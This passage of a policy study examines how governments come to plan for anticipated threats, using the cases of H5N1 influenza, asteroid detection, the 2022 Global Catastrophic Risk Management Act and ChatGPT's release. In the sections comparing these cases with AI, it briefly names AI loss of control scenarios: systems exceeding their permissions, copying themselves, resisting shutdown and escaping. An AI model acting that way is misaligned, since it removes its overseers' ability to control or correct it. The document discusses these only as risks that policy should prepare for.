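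These numbers were small, but officials could consider them alongside the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed more than half a million Americans. The Congressional Research Service (2005) compared the severity of H5N1 with that of the 1918 strain, which may have killed up to 2 per cent of the world's population. Officials could see from the case count how often the new virus was infecting humans, and from the 1918 pandemic how bad the result might be if it began to spread between them. SARS, a different virus that infected more than 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed nearly 800, had recently shown how disruptive an outbreak could be.

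Federal health officials had worked on pandemic plans since the early 1990s and published a draft in August 2004, so a proposal was ready. In the summer of 2005 President George W. Bush read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic. His homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, later recalled that he returned from holiday wanting a national plan. Then Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. Route Fifty's *Bush sets strategy for dealing with flu pandemic* (2005) connected the influenza announcement with the failures of preparation for the hurricane, which were "still fresh". Katrina was therefore a focusing event in the background, although it was a different kind of hazard. It made being unprepared embarrassing, and officials already had a specific threat to prepare for in H5N1 influenza.

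Bush (2005), in *Remarks on the National Strategy for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness and Response*, said there was no evidence that a pandemic was imminent and asked Congress for $7.1 billion anyway. The request included:

- $2.8 billion to speed up the development of cell-culture vaccines, which manufacturers can produce faster than vaccines grown in chicken eggs
- $1.2 billion for enough of an existing H5N1 vaccine for 20 million people
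- $1 billion for antiviral drugs
- $583 million for preparedness at home, of which $100 million would help states complete and exercise their plans
- $251 million to help other countries detect and contain outbreaks

The Office of Management and Budget (2005) put the combined cost of vaccines, antivirals and related development at $6.242 billion, about 88 per cent of the total. Most of the money would therefore buy products from companies. Bush had met the heads of vaccine firms, who promised to cooperate. He also asked Congress to protect vaccine makers from lawsuits, which he blamed for leaving only one manufacturer able to produce influenza vaccine domestically. The health secretary presented the request to a Senate subcommittee the next day (Leavitt, 2005, *Pandemic Influenza*).

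In December 2005, Cabinet members rehearsed a pandemic in a tabletop exercise, and Congress granted $3.8 billion and passed a law that gave the companies liability protection. Congress added about $2.3 billion the following June. In May 2006 the White House published an implementation plan with more than 300 tasks for federal departments. The plan put the Department of Health and Human Services in charge of the medical response and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of coordinating the rest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, said in 2007 that the division of responsibilities between the two departments still needed to be clarified and tested.

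H5N1 fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly. It was rare and revealed a possible future harm, but the harm built up over years and fell mainly on poultry workers in another part of the world, and officials knew about it well before most Americans did. Still, the threat it revealed received funding, a plan and named leads, which is more than most focusing events achieve.

### How the attention faded

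H5N1 never infected more than about 120 people in a year, and it did not begin spreading easily between humans. The money to prepare for it had come as emergency funding, so it did not renew automatically each year. In 2009 a different strain, swine influenza, caused a pandemic, and Congress debated the response at length. According to DeLeo and colleagues, though, most of the resulting policy concerned money for vaccines. The federal government also distributed tens of millions of respirator masks from its stockpile that year and did not replace most of them, and hospitals ran short in 2020.

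One reason for the neglect is that successful preparation is invisible, whereas legislators who fund relief can meet the people it helped. In *Getting Ready for Disaster*, an article about the work of the political scientist Rob DeLeo, Murphy writes that politicians want to see obvious results for the money they spend. DeLeo's example was planning for an avian influenza outbreak that never came, so nobody could test the plans in practice. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on relief than on preparedness in most fields.

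Still, some of what officials built in 2005 and 2006 outlasted the interest. The health department published an updated influenza plan in 2017, and by then manufacturers had a licensed cell-culture influenza vaccine. This agrees with the earlier finding that organisational activity can have lasting results after public concern has passed. The stockpile shows that such results also need someone with a budget to maintain them.

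### Indicators that do the work of events

In *Anticipatory Policymaking* (2015), DeLeo distinguishes ordinary policy problems, which are already causing harm, from "anticipatory problems", which people project into the future. Focusing events are of little use for anticipatory problems because officials want to prevent the event. Feedback from existing programmes doesn't help much either if no programme exists, which leaves indicators as the main way to draw attention to the problem.

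Diseases suit this account unusually well. Murphy reports that DeLeo considers case and death counts relatively unambiguous, and forecasters can use them to estimate how an outbreak will develop. But people still have to present the counts as the sign of an emerging crisis to get the issue on the agenda, and others may block it with a competing interpretation. The officials who cited H5N1 could point to the 1918 pandemic to support their interpretation, and few people had much reason to contest it.

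DeLeo's two other cases are nanotechnology and global warming, where anticipation led to less action. Some toxicologists worried that particles of the materials nanotechnology produces, which are engineered at the scale of atoms and molecules, might damage the lungs. But there was no equivalent of the weekly case count, and DeLeo treats the subject as a balance of risks against benefits. Congress passed a nanotechnology law in 2003 whose main purpose was to fund research and development. When a government is eager to promote something that might cause harm, and nobody can show the harm growing, concern about it tends to become a research topic.

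Global warming posed a different problem, since scientists had excellent indicators, but these were not enough where powerful groups would lose by the response. Measurements of carbon dioxide and temperature went back decades, and the basic mechanism was not in serious scientific dispute. Acting on this evidence, however, meant imposing costs on large industries and their customers. People who accepted the problem also disagreed over whether to cut emissions or adapt to the warming, and DeLeo's chapter is organised around this choice. A bill to cap American emissions passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but never came to a vote in the Senate.

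### A statistical test of attention to disease

The 2021 study by DeLeo and colleagues, which supplied much of the theory above, also tested how closely attention follows case counts. They counted mentions of COVID-19, SARS, avian influenza, swine influenza and Ebola in the *Congressional Record* and in the headlines and opening paragraphs of the *New York Times* for each of the 103 quarters from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. To explain these counts, they used the number of human cases worldwide in each quarter, taken from World Health Organization reports, and treated the 2014 Ebola epidemic separately from other Ebola outbreaks.

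The study used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary too widely for the simplest count model. To compare outbreaks of very different sizes, it put the case counts on a common scale and reported the change in the outcome associated with a rise of one standard deviation, a measure of how much a case count typically varied over the period.

| Outbreak | Size of the rise in cases | *Congressional Record* entries | *New York Times* stories |
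|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | About 1.73 million | Up almost 70% | Up more than 300% |
| SARS | About 685 | Up 16% | Up 32% |
| Avian influenza | About 8 | Up 32% | No significant effect |
| Ebola, 2014 | About 1,526 | No significant effect | Up 39% |

Swine influenza and the other Ebola outbreaks had no significant effect on either measure, and the effect of SARS on Congress was only weakly significant. In a simpler model that left out COVID-19 and combined the other diseases, a rise of about 39,500 cases was associated with 26 per cent more entries in Congress and 48 per cent more newspaper stories.

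The avian influenza row matters most for preparedness. Eight more human cases in a quarter, all far from the United States, were associated with about a third more entries in the *Congressional Record*. Legislators were responding to what the cases might lead to. The model showed no matching rise in newspaper coverage, which might suggest that the issue reached Congress through officials and experts rather than the press. The newspaper result is shaky, however, because the researchers searched for "avian influenza" and many newspaper stories would have said "bird flu".

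The effect sizes also need caution. DeLeo and colleagues read the model's coefficients directly as percentage changes, but in the usual form of this regression, a coefficient *b* multiplies the expected count by *e* to the power *b*. The two readings nearly agree for small coefficients, so the avian influenza figure for Congress, 0.318, becomes a 37 per cent rise instead of 32. But the COVID-19 coefficients of 0.706 and 3.394 would mean a doubling of entries in Congress and roughly a thirtyfold rise in newspaper stories, and the newspaper figure is hard to believe. The ranking of the outbreaks is more reliable than the exact percentages. The COVID-19 estimates also rest on about nine months of data, as the researchers warn.

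COVID-19 took over the agenda of Congress and the press, but it fully met only the condition about harm in the classic definition of a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues found that it was rare but not sudden, since nearly a month passed between its identification in China and the first reported American case. It was also global rather than confined to a definable place. Officials knew of it before the public did. Chinese authorities reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, the Food and Drug Administration had issued emergency testing protocols by 4 January, and the first *New York Times* story appeared on 6 January.

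Between March and August 2020, Congress passed eleven laws in response to COVID-19, including a relief package of about $2 trillion. DeLeo and colleagues classify most of this legislation as relief and adjustment, with little that would prevent or prepare for another pandemic. They propose sorting events by how quickly the indicators rise and how long the event lasts. COVID-19 rose fast and lasted long, so legislators were busy with the emergency throughout. H5N1 rose slowly over several years, which left time to reconsider how agencies would manage an emergency and who would be liable for a faulty vaccine. A government that waits for a fast-rising indicator may therefore lose the chance to prepare.

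### Asteroids: four possible triggers

The impact of an asteroid more than about a kilometre wide would throw enough dust into the stratosphere to cool the planet and ruin harvests. Morrison, a NASA scientist, told a House subcommittee that each person's risk of dying this way was about one in a million per year (*The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, 2002). He added that the danger was not really a matter of chance, because any large asteroid on a collision course is already in orbit, and astronomers who find it can predict the impact decades ahead.

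In 1991 the House science committee wrote that it was "only prudent to assess the nature of the threat". Its chairman, George Brown, who held a physics degree and kept returning to the subject, is the clearest policy entrepreneur in this case. NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, a 1992 report requested by Congress, proposed a network of telescopes that could find up to a thousand near-Earth asteroids a month, when astronomers were finding only a few. The network would cut the time needed for a nearly complete census of the large ones from several centuries to about 25 years. According to Landis, Johnson and Fast, in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, the plan called for six telescopes at a cost of about $50 million, plus $10 million to $15 million a year to run them. NASA did not build the network. Morrison remembered very little support outside the committee.

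In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter while astronomers around the world watched. That same week, the House committee asked for a plan to catalogue large asteroids and comets within ten years, and in August NASA appointed a group under Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, to write it. But the group's 1995 report fared much the same as the earlier one. Morrison (2000), in *NEO News*, recalled that NASA, in its cover letter to Congress, in effect rejected the report's recommendations.

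NASA made its commitment in 1998. In March of that year, a message about the asteroid 1997 XF11 that astronomers had meant for a few colleagues reached the press. According to EarthSky, many outlets suggested that Earth was doomed, until a fuller calculation showed it had never been in danger. The film *Deep Impact*, about a comet on a collision course with Earth, opened on 8 May. On 21 May, NASA official Carl Pilcher told a House subcommittee that the agency would find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects wider than one kilometre within ten years. NASA raised its search budget to about $3.5 million a year, opened a programme office and refurbished old telescopes instead of building new ones. It reached the goal at the end of 2010, about two years late.

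In 2005 Congress gave NASA a harder target, which was to find 90 per cent of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. The act was named after Brown, who had died in 1999. On 15 February 2013, an 18-metre object exploded above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs, damaging buildings and injuring more than 1,000 people. In January 2016 NASA established its Planetary Defense Coordination Office, and the White House's science council released the first national strategy the same year.

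| Event | Fit with Birkland's conditions | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard report, 1992 | Poor: a study, with no sudden harm | NASA did not build the proposed network |
| Comet impact on Jupiter, 1994 | Partial: rare and public, but astronomers had predicted it and it hurt nobody | Congress asked for a ten-year plan, which NASA largely rejected |
| False alarm over 1997 XF11, 1998 | Partial: sudden and public, but the danger was never real | NASA committed itself to a survey about two months later |
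| Chelyabinsk explosion, 2013 | Good on all five | NASA opened a dedicated office nearly three years later |

The case that the Jupiter impact triggered the programme is that Congress acted within days and that Landis and colleagues, who worked on the programme, call the impact a "significant impetus" that eventually led to it. The impact revived a proposal that was already two years old. But the four-year wait that followed makes it hard to give the comet all the credit, and the timing of the false alarm suggests that it may also have contributed. Morrison mentions the false alarm and several television documentaries as part of the background in early 1998, but says he is unsure of the exact order of events.

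Chelyabinsk fits the definition best, and Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* places the 2016 office after it as a sign of growing concern about impacts. But *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025) reports that officials justified creating the office with a recommendation from the inspector general's own 2014 audit, which found one executive running a loosely organised set of projects. The inspector general has some interest in crediting its own audit, but the programme had also grown before the office existed, from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG* attributes that growth partly to the 140-metre target and partly to President Obama's plan for a mission to an asteroid.

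No single trigger explains the whole sequence. The threat reached the "assessed" stage in 1992, before any of the dramatic events, with a report and a determined committee chairman. It reached "planned for" only after Chelyabinsk. So the asteroid case supports the claim that governments can prepare without a disaster, but it does not show that they can prepare without events. The events seem to have brought forward decisions that a small group had already worked out, and the ones before 2013 did this without hurting anybody.

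The 2023 version of the national strategy for asteroid impacts gives roles to 17 federal bodies, and NASA has helped run five exercises, one every two years, in which officials rehearse their response to an impact. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. If an object wider than ten metres has at least a 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth, NASA must alert the White House, Congress and other agencies. The asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that threshold in January 2025 and the alerts went out. By late February, further observations had reduced the estimated risk to almost zero.

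The coordination office has far fewer staff than the plan suggests. In May 2025 one full-time civil servant was overseeing it, with one contractor. By April of that year NASA had found only about 45 per cent of the 140-metre objects, against a target of 90 per cent by 2020. Congress responded to the missed target in 2022 by requiring an annual report until NASA reaches 90 per cent, and Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025) describes another House hearing on the subject in May 2025. A numerical goal in law gives legislators a reason to return to the threat each year, even when no asteroid has hit. The influenza strategy had no comparable target.

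### How loss of control over AI compares

| Threat | Agreed measurement | Known mechanism | Past example | Industry opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | Human cases and deaths | Yes | 1918, 1957, 1968 | Little; vaccine makers gained |
| Asteroid impact | Objects found, by size and orbit | Yes | Siberian explosion of 1908 | None |
| Nanotechnology | None for the feared harm | Uncertain | None | Industry and government were promoting it |
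| Global warming | Temperature, carbon dioxide | Yes | None on this scale in recorded history | Strong |
| AI loss of control | None for the harm itself | Disputed | None | Likely for rules on developers |

AI looks more like nanotechnology and global warming, the two cases where anticipation stalled, than like the two where it worked. Developers and researchers have test scores, but these show what a system can do under test conditions, not how likely it is to escape control. Human cases of H5N1 were closer to the danger itself, because in each one the virus did part of what a pandemic strain would do. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a count of incidents in which systems exceeded their permissions. To make that count persuasive, someone would need to keep a single tally under a single definition, as the World Health Organization did for influenza. The definitions that Stix and colleagues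 compared differ so much that two people counting honestly could reach very different totals.

A measurement can be useful without being exact. In 2014 NASA's Office of Inspector General reported that the agency had found about 10 per cent of the 140-metre asteroids, a figure quoted in SpaceRef's *NASA OIG Report*. In 2025 the same office put the share for that month of 2014 at 24 per cent, presumably because astronomers had revised their estimate of the total. The revision caused no scandal, because people agreed on what an asteroid was and why finding more of them helped.

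Officials in 2005 did not know how likely an influenza pandemic was, but they knew that the missing step was easy spread from person to person, and they could watch for it. People who work on AI risk disagree about which missing step matters, and some doubt that AI could lead to loss of control at all. Agreement on a few observable steps, such as a system copying itself and resisting shutdown outside a test, would give emergency planners something similar to watch for. They would still lack a precedent like the 1918 pandemic, which lets a minister see that the worst case is possible without relying on theory.

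The last column of the table may be less discouraging than it looks. Under the influenza strategy, the government bought products from the companies affected and protected them from lawsuits, and the asteroid survey paid observatories. Neither program required an industry to stop doing something profitable. Rules on how developers train or release AI systems would, and they seem likely to meet the kind of opposition that climate policy met. A contingency plan would demand less. It would specify which department leads, how officials would learn of an incident and whom they would call to shut a system down, and the government would bear most of the cost. AI could therefore reach "planned for" before the argument over regulation is settled, much as the United States planned for hurricanes worsened by warming without agreeing on emissions.

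### What two successes can show

These cases are worth studying because governments did plan, but cases selected that way cannot show how often measurement leads to a plan. For every threat like H5N1 that got a strategy, there may be several with clear indicators and capable advocates that did not, and those are much harder to find because they left few documents. The four features in the table are a reasonable guess at what mattered, but two successes and two disappointments are too few to separate their effects. Both successes also come from one country and concern natural hazards, where nobody has to admit fault in advance.

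Governments can also prepare for a disaster that never comes. In February 1976 a new swine influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. Officials recalled the 1918 pandemic, as they would again in 2005, and President Ford launched a campaign to vaccinate the whole country. About 45 million people had received the vaccine when health officials stopped the campaign that December, after reports linked it to a rare paralysing nerve disorder. The government had a measurement, a mechanism and a historical example, and it acted quickly on them, but the episode became a standard warning against overreaction. A study that began with every threat specialists were measuring in, say, 1975 and followed each for thirty years would include Fort Dix along with H5N1 and give a much better idea of the odds.

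## The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022

In December 2022 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security and its Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess dangers that could set back civilisation or end human life. The resulting assessment, which RAND wrote in 2024, included AI alongside asteroids and pandemics, although no AI system had ever caused a disaster. The law therefore shows that AI can enter official risk assessment without a focusing event, and that its inclusion may have little effect.

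### From Senate bill to defence act

Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 June 2022. Peters chaired the committee that received it, and Portman was its senior Republican. The committee adopted a revised text on 3 August and approved it by voice vote, with ten senators present.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill, presents the sponsors' case in two paragraphs. The committee argued that catastrophes are unlikely and hard to foresee, but that the government should be better prepared for them. It relied on two 2021 publications, a survey of catastrophic risks by the Global Challenges Foundation and a long-range forecast by the National Intelligence Council. AI appears in one sentence, as a technology that people might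 abuse. The committee did not mention the possibility that an AI system could escape its operators' control.

COVID-19, then in its third year, may have made senators more willing to think about catastrophe, much as Hurricane Katrina made them more willing to think about influenza in 2005. The committee cited expert opinion, but not COVID-19 or any event or measurement specific to AI.

On 23 December the proposal became law as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023. Congress passes such an act every year, and legislators often attach smaller measures that would struggle to get their own vote, so the proposal did not need public alarm to pass.

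The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 lost several features before it passed. The committee's version required the president to create an interagency committee within 90 days, with a senior presidential representative as co-chair. It also required a report on whether plans for keeping the government running were adequate for each risk, and publication of the government's strategy for catastrophic incidents. The final text, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, contains none of these requirements. It assigns the work to the secretary of homeland security and the FEMA administrator, who must coordinate with officials from across the government, and gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate.

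### What the law requires

The law does not name AI, but its examples of catastrophic threats in the U.S. Code end with "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". Because it includes accidental threats, this wording is broader than the committee's concern about abuse and could cover loss of control. AI became one of the six hazards when Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned the assessment.

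| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on global catastrophic and existential risk | Homeland Security, with FEMA | December 2023, then every ten years |
| Add an annex on catastrophic incidents to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan | Homeland Security, with FEMA | None |
| Hold an exercise to test the strategy in the annex | FEMA | One year after the annex |
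| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | Homeland Security, with FEMA | One year after the exercise |

Under the U.S. Code, the first report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences stated separately. It must also list the possible threats, explain the assessment's limitations, forecast how the risk will change over ten years and recommend legislation. The law requires separate estimates for each threat only "where reasonably feasible and credible", a condition that mattered a great deal for AI.

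Federal Interagency Operational Plans describe how departments work together in an emergency. The new annex would explain how the government would provide food, water, shelter, communications, health care and public safety after a catastrophe. Planners have to assume that much critical infrastructure has failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are at war or otherwise unable to help much.

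The annex covers the consequences of a catastrophe, whatever the cause, so Homeland Security could complete it without mentioning AI. The annex would be useful if an AI system disabled the power grid, but it would not tell officials how to find or stop the system, or whom to call at the company that built it.

The timetable is also weak. Homeland Security has no deadline for writing the annex, and the deadlines for the exercise and the final report both depend on it. The year allowed for the exercise begins only once the annex is written.

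### How RAND judged AI

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues produced *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) at a research centre that RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security. RAND announced the assessment on 31 October 2024 in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (RAND, 2024), about ten months after the report to Congress was due. The assessment includes a disclaimer that its results are not necessarily the department's official opinion. But the department commissioned it to meet a legal duty, and Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, described it as the department's own publication.

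| Hazard | Likelihood | Response and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | "Not applicable" |
| Asteroids and comets | City-sized devastation about every 100 years; global devastation about every 10 million | Evacuation and coordinated planetary defence |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 per cent | Stockpiles and continuity of government |
| Climate change | Less than 1 per cent for warming above 4°C | More of the existing disaster response |
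| Severe pandemics | Natural ones increasing; little evidence on engineered ones | Faster vaccines and treatments |
| Supervolcanoes | About every 15,000 years | Warnings, evacuation and replacement supplies |

Willis and colleagues treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, because it has no physical effect of its own. Malicious people might use it to design a pathogen, for example, or it might influence important systems in ways nobody intended. A warning system could wrongly report a nuclear attack and lead a president to retaliate, which they thought was much more likely than AI launching weapons by itself. They found too little evidence that such effects would cause a global catastrophe within 30 years.

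They discussed loss of control under the heading "Global Human Disempowerment". They wrote that its likelihood over a century is unknowable, but they saw "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years. They called the hypotheses about it thought exercises from "philosophical AI circles". They also asked what a highly capable system would have to do to cause a catastrophe, a question that people who worry about loss of control do not all answer in the same way.

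The 30-year claim is harder to defend. Willis and colleagues define deep uncertainty as a condition in which analysts don't know or can't agree on how the relevant forces interact, how probable the outcomes are or how to value them. If that describes AI, a lack of evidence is a reason to withhold judgement about the next 30 years as well as the next 100. The claim has only two citations, one on AI consciousness and the other on whether language models really acquire abilities suddenly. Neither is a study of whether people could lose control of an AI system.

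The evidence also predates AI systems that could work for hours without supervision. The team searched its databases on 11 September 2023 for work published since 2013, although the chapter on AI includes some later developments, such as the international declaration on AI safety made at Bletchley Park that November. A sceptical reading was therefore more reasonable then than it would be after the agent incidents of 2026.

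The assessment reports surveys of expert opinion but gives them little weight. In one study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 per cent. By comparison, the assessment's annual rate for supervolcanic eruptions implies a chance of about 0.2 per cent over 30 years. An opinion poll is much weaker evidence than a geological record, and many of the participants had studied existential risk, so they may have been more worried than most researchers. Still, the assessment proposes ways to respond to a supervolcano but not to an AI catastrophe.

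Willis and colleagues explained the "not applicable" entry by saying that AI could cause a catastrophe in too many undefined ways for a review of recovery measures to be practical. That is a good reason not to write a detailed recovery plan, but it doesn't justify having no plan, because officials can decide who would lead and how companies would alert them without knowing what form the emergency will take. The assessment also recommends keeping the ability to modify or roll back AI systems that cause harm, which it counts as prevention but an emergency planner would probably call response. RAND researchers have since produced exercises for officials and a report on responding to loss of control.

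Two of the assessment's general recommendations are also in tension over AI. The assessment recommends writing plans for hazards where the evidence is adequate, which excludes AI, and using scenarios, games and exercises where uncertainty will persist, with AI among the examples. A government that followed both recommendations would rehearse an AI emergency without having a plan to test.

### The annex, the exercise and FEMA

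Willis and colleagues described their assessment as the foundation for meeting the law's other requirements, which suggests that the annex had not been written by late 2024. It is unclear whether Homeland Security has since written it, whether any federal catastrophe plan now covers AI, or whether FEMA has held the exercise. Congress dropped the requirement to publish the strategy, so an annex could exist without the public knowing. The law also requires Homeland Security to report on the exercise only to Congress.

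The Federation of American Scientists' May 2026 booklet, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, recommends that policymakers build early-warning indicators for AI and invest in incident reporting and crisis response. It does not mention the 2022 law. This only hints that a gap remained, since the booklet is short and an unpublished annex would not have changed its advice.

FEMA's role in an AI emergency is legally uncertain. The agency mostly acts after presidential declarations under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), these declarations generally cover natural disasters, or fires, floods and explosions from any cause. An AI system spreading through computer networks would not fit any of these categories, at least at first.

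FEMA can also act without a declaration if the president or the secretary of homeland security asks it to coordinate the federal response to an incident, and it deployed for 11 such incidents in 2022 and 2023. Presidents have also stretched the definition of an emergency. Jimmy Carter declared emergencies over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York in 1978 and over the arrival of Cuban refugees in Florida in 1980, when the law still included any "other catastrophe". Congress later revised the law, but COVID-19 still received a Stafford Act declaration. In an AI incident, FEMA would therefore probably coordinate other agencies and look after the people affected, at the president's request. It has no special expertise in AI and no power to make a developer shut down a system.

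FEMA may not keep its present form. President Trump has suggested dissolving it, and a council he appointed to review it delivered its recommendations in May 2026. Bills in Congress range from making FEMA an independent, cabinet-level agency to abolishing it and giving disaster money to the states. While its future is uncertain, FEMA has little reason to take on a task that has no deadline and concerns unfamiliar hazards.

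### Why AI stopped at "assessed"

Federal officials had discussed AI for years before the law led to a formal assessment of its risks. The government received that assessment, which included a chapter on AI, in 2024. Loss of control was assessed only in the weak sense that the report considered it and set it aside. There is no evidence that the law has led to plans for either risk.

The low evidence rating is one possible explanation, since RAND advised planning only where the evidence was adequate. But the annex covers catastrophes in general, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, so if nobody has written it, RAND's doubts about AI cannot be the reason. Weaknesses in the law would better explain such a delay. If the annex does exist, the low rating would be a good explanation for any failure to include AI.

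One such weakness is that the law provides no funds of its own. The Congressional Budget Office did not estimate what the bill would cost agencies to carry out. The 2005 influenza strategy, by contrast, came with billions of dollars, which gave health officials and vaccine companies reasons to keep working on the problem.

The law also makes no official responsible for AI. Homeland Security and FEMA have to coordinate, but Congress removed the presidential co-chair who might have pressed slow departments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk* argues for a body responsible for keeping plans for such risks up to date and tested, and acknowledges that some people will call it unnecessary bureaucracy. That objection is reasonable for a single hazard, but weaker here because many departments share the work and none is responsible for all of it.

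Including the proposal in the defence act helped it pass but probably made it easier to neglect afterwards. A voice vote in committee leaves no record of who supported a bill, and a few pages in a huge defence law attract little news coverage. Research on the issue-attention cycle found that organisations tend to act on an issue around the peak of public concern, and this law had no such peak. Portman left the Senate less than two weeks after his proposal became law, whereas George Brown kept returning to asteroids for years.

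Congress could have made up for the lack of attention by requiring frequent updates, as it does with the annual report on NASA's asteroid search. The next assessment under the 2022 law is not due until December 2033. Until then, unless Homeland Security updates the current assessment, its conclusion about loss of control will rest largely on research gathered in September 2023.

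## Two model releases as triggers: ChatGPT in 2022 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022, less than four weeks before the 2022 act became law. The release did not prompt the act, which senators had introduced as a bill in June. Over the following year, however, ChatGPT drew far more official attention to AI than the act had, even though there had been no accident.

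A product release is an unusual trigger because it usually harms nobody by itself, and the company chooses the date and gives the first account of what the product means. But Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal a possible future harm, so a release can in principle qualify as a focusing event. In 2022, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to everyone and left outsiders to argue about where it might lead. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to offer it to the public because of what it could do.

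### ChatGPT as a potential focusing event

ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. According to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023), a paper on its social effects, no consumer application had grown faster up to then. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Twitter posts about ChatGPT, treats the launch as both a focusing event and a "media event", a carefully staged occasion that directs a large public's attention to one thing. Whether the launch was staged is debatable, because OpenAI released ChatGPT with little ceremony as a free "research preview", and users created most of the spectacle by posting their conversations. OpenAI's image generator, DALL·E, had caused much less discussion.

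ChatGPT met Birkland's condition of simultaneous knowledge better than most accidents do, because policymakers and the public could try it at the same time. The release was also fairly sudden, and nothing quite like it had happened before. It fit the other two conditions badly, because nobody could say which place or group stood to be hurt, and the possible harm was a matter of interpretation. Users saw a program that wrote fluently and sometimes made things up, and the recipes and school essays it produced did not suggest that an AI system might escape human control.

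### From the pause letter to Bletchley

Researchers and campaigners supplied that interpretation over the next few months. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, and the Swedish physicist Max Tegmark led the initiative. The signatories, who included AI researchers and company heads, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one.

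No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government ordered one, but the letter started a dispute about which risks deserved attention. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) recount in *Setting the AI Agenda* that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and her co-authors replied with a statement, published by the DAIR Institute, that called for a focus on concrete, present risks. A 2026 open letter on pacing AI repeated the demand to slow down.

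On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, along with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises the AI industry. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened with a recording of a cloned version of his own voice, reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Altman suggested a federal agency to license the most capable models and safety tests that models would have to pass. One of his examples was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Senators heard about loss of control early, but as a risk for a regulator to screen for. The discussion was mostly about what companies should do before releasing a model, and much less about what officials should do if a dangerous one escaped. Blumenthal later wrote his bill on loss of control with the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley.

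Two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed the methods behind modern AI. Governments have emergency plans for pandemics and nuclear war, so the comparison suggested that they should prepare for AI risks too. The statement contained no policy proposals, which probably made it easier for people who disagreed about remedies to sign.

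By then the British government had promised £100 million to a new taskforce on AI models, and in June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host an international summit. It was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, intentional or not, and acknowledged problems of control. Around the same time, Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of its own.

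The binding response to ChatGPT came from the European Union, where the Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. The legislators added duties for the makers of general-purpose models. The Option Space, a newsletter that has applied Kingdon's framework to the release, lists the amended act, the researchers' open letters and the new institutes as results of the policy window. As with the Oil Pollution Act, the event changed a proposal that legislators were already considering.

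### How much attention changed, and attention to what

Several research teams measured how news coverage of AI changed after ChatGPT's launch. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares English-language news from before and after the launch and reports that attention to AI rose tenfold in the following six months. The paper also sorts sentences by semantic frame, the type of situation a sentence describes, and reports more sentences about people making statements and about leadership. Experts and leaders had a bigger part in the coverage, and articles linked AI more closely with danger.

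In Sweden, Bruinsma and colleagues studied who was arguing about AI in newspaper opinion pieces. They searched a newspaper archive for pieces published between January 2000 and 25 October 2023, found 318 that mentioned AI and kept the 74 that were actually about it. Three Swedish-speaking academics divided these among themselves and judged whether each piece centred on a short-term risk (a concrete problem in the present), a long-term risk (a hypothetical scenario or a threat to human existence) or no risk.

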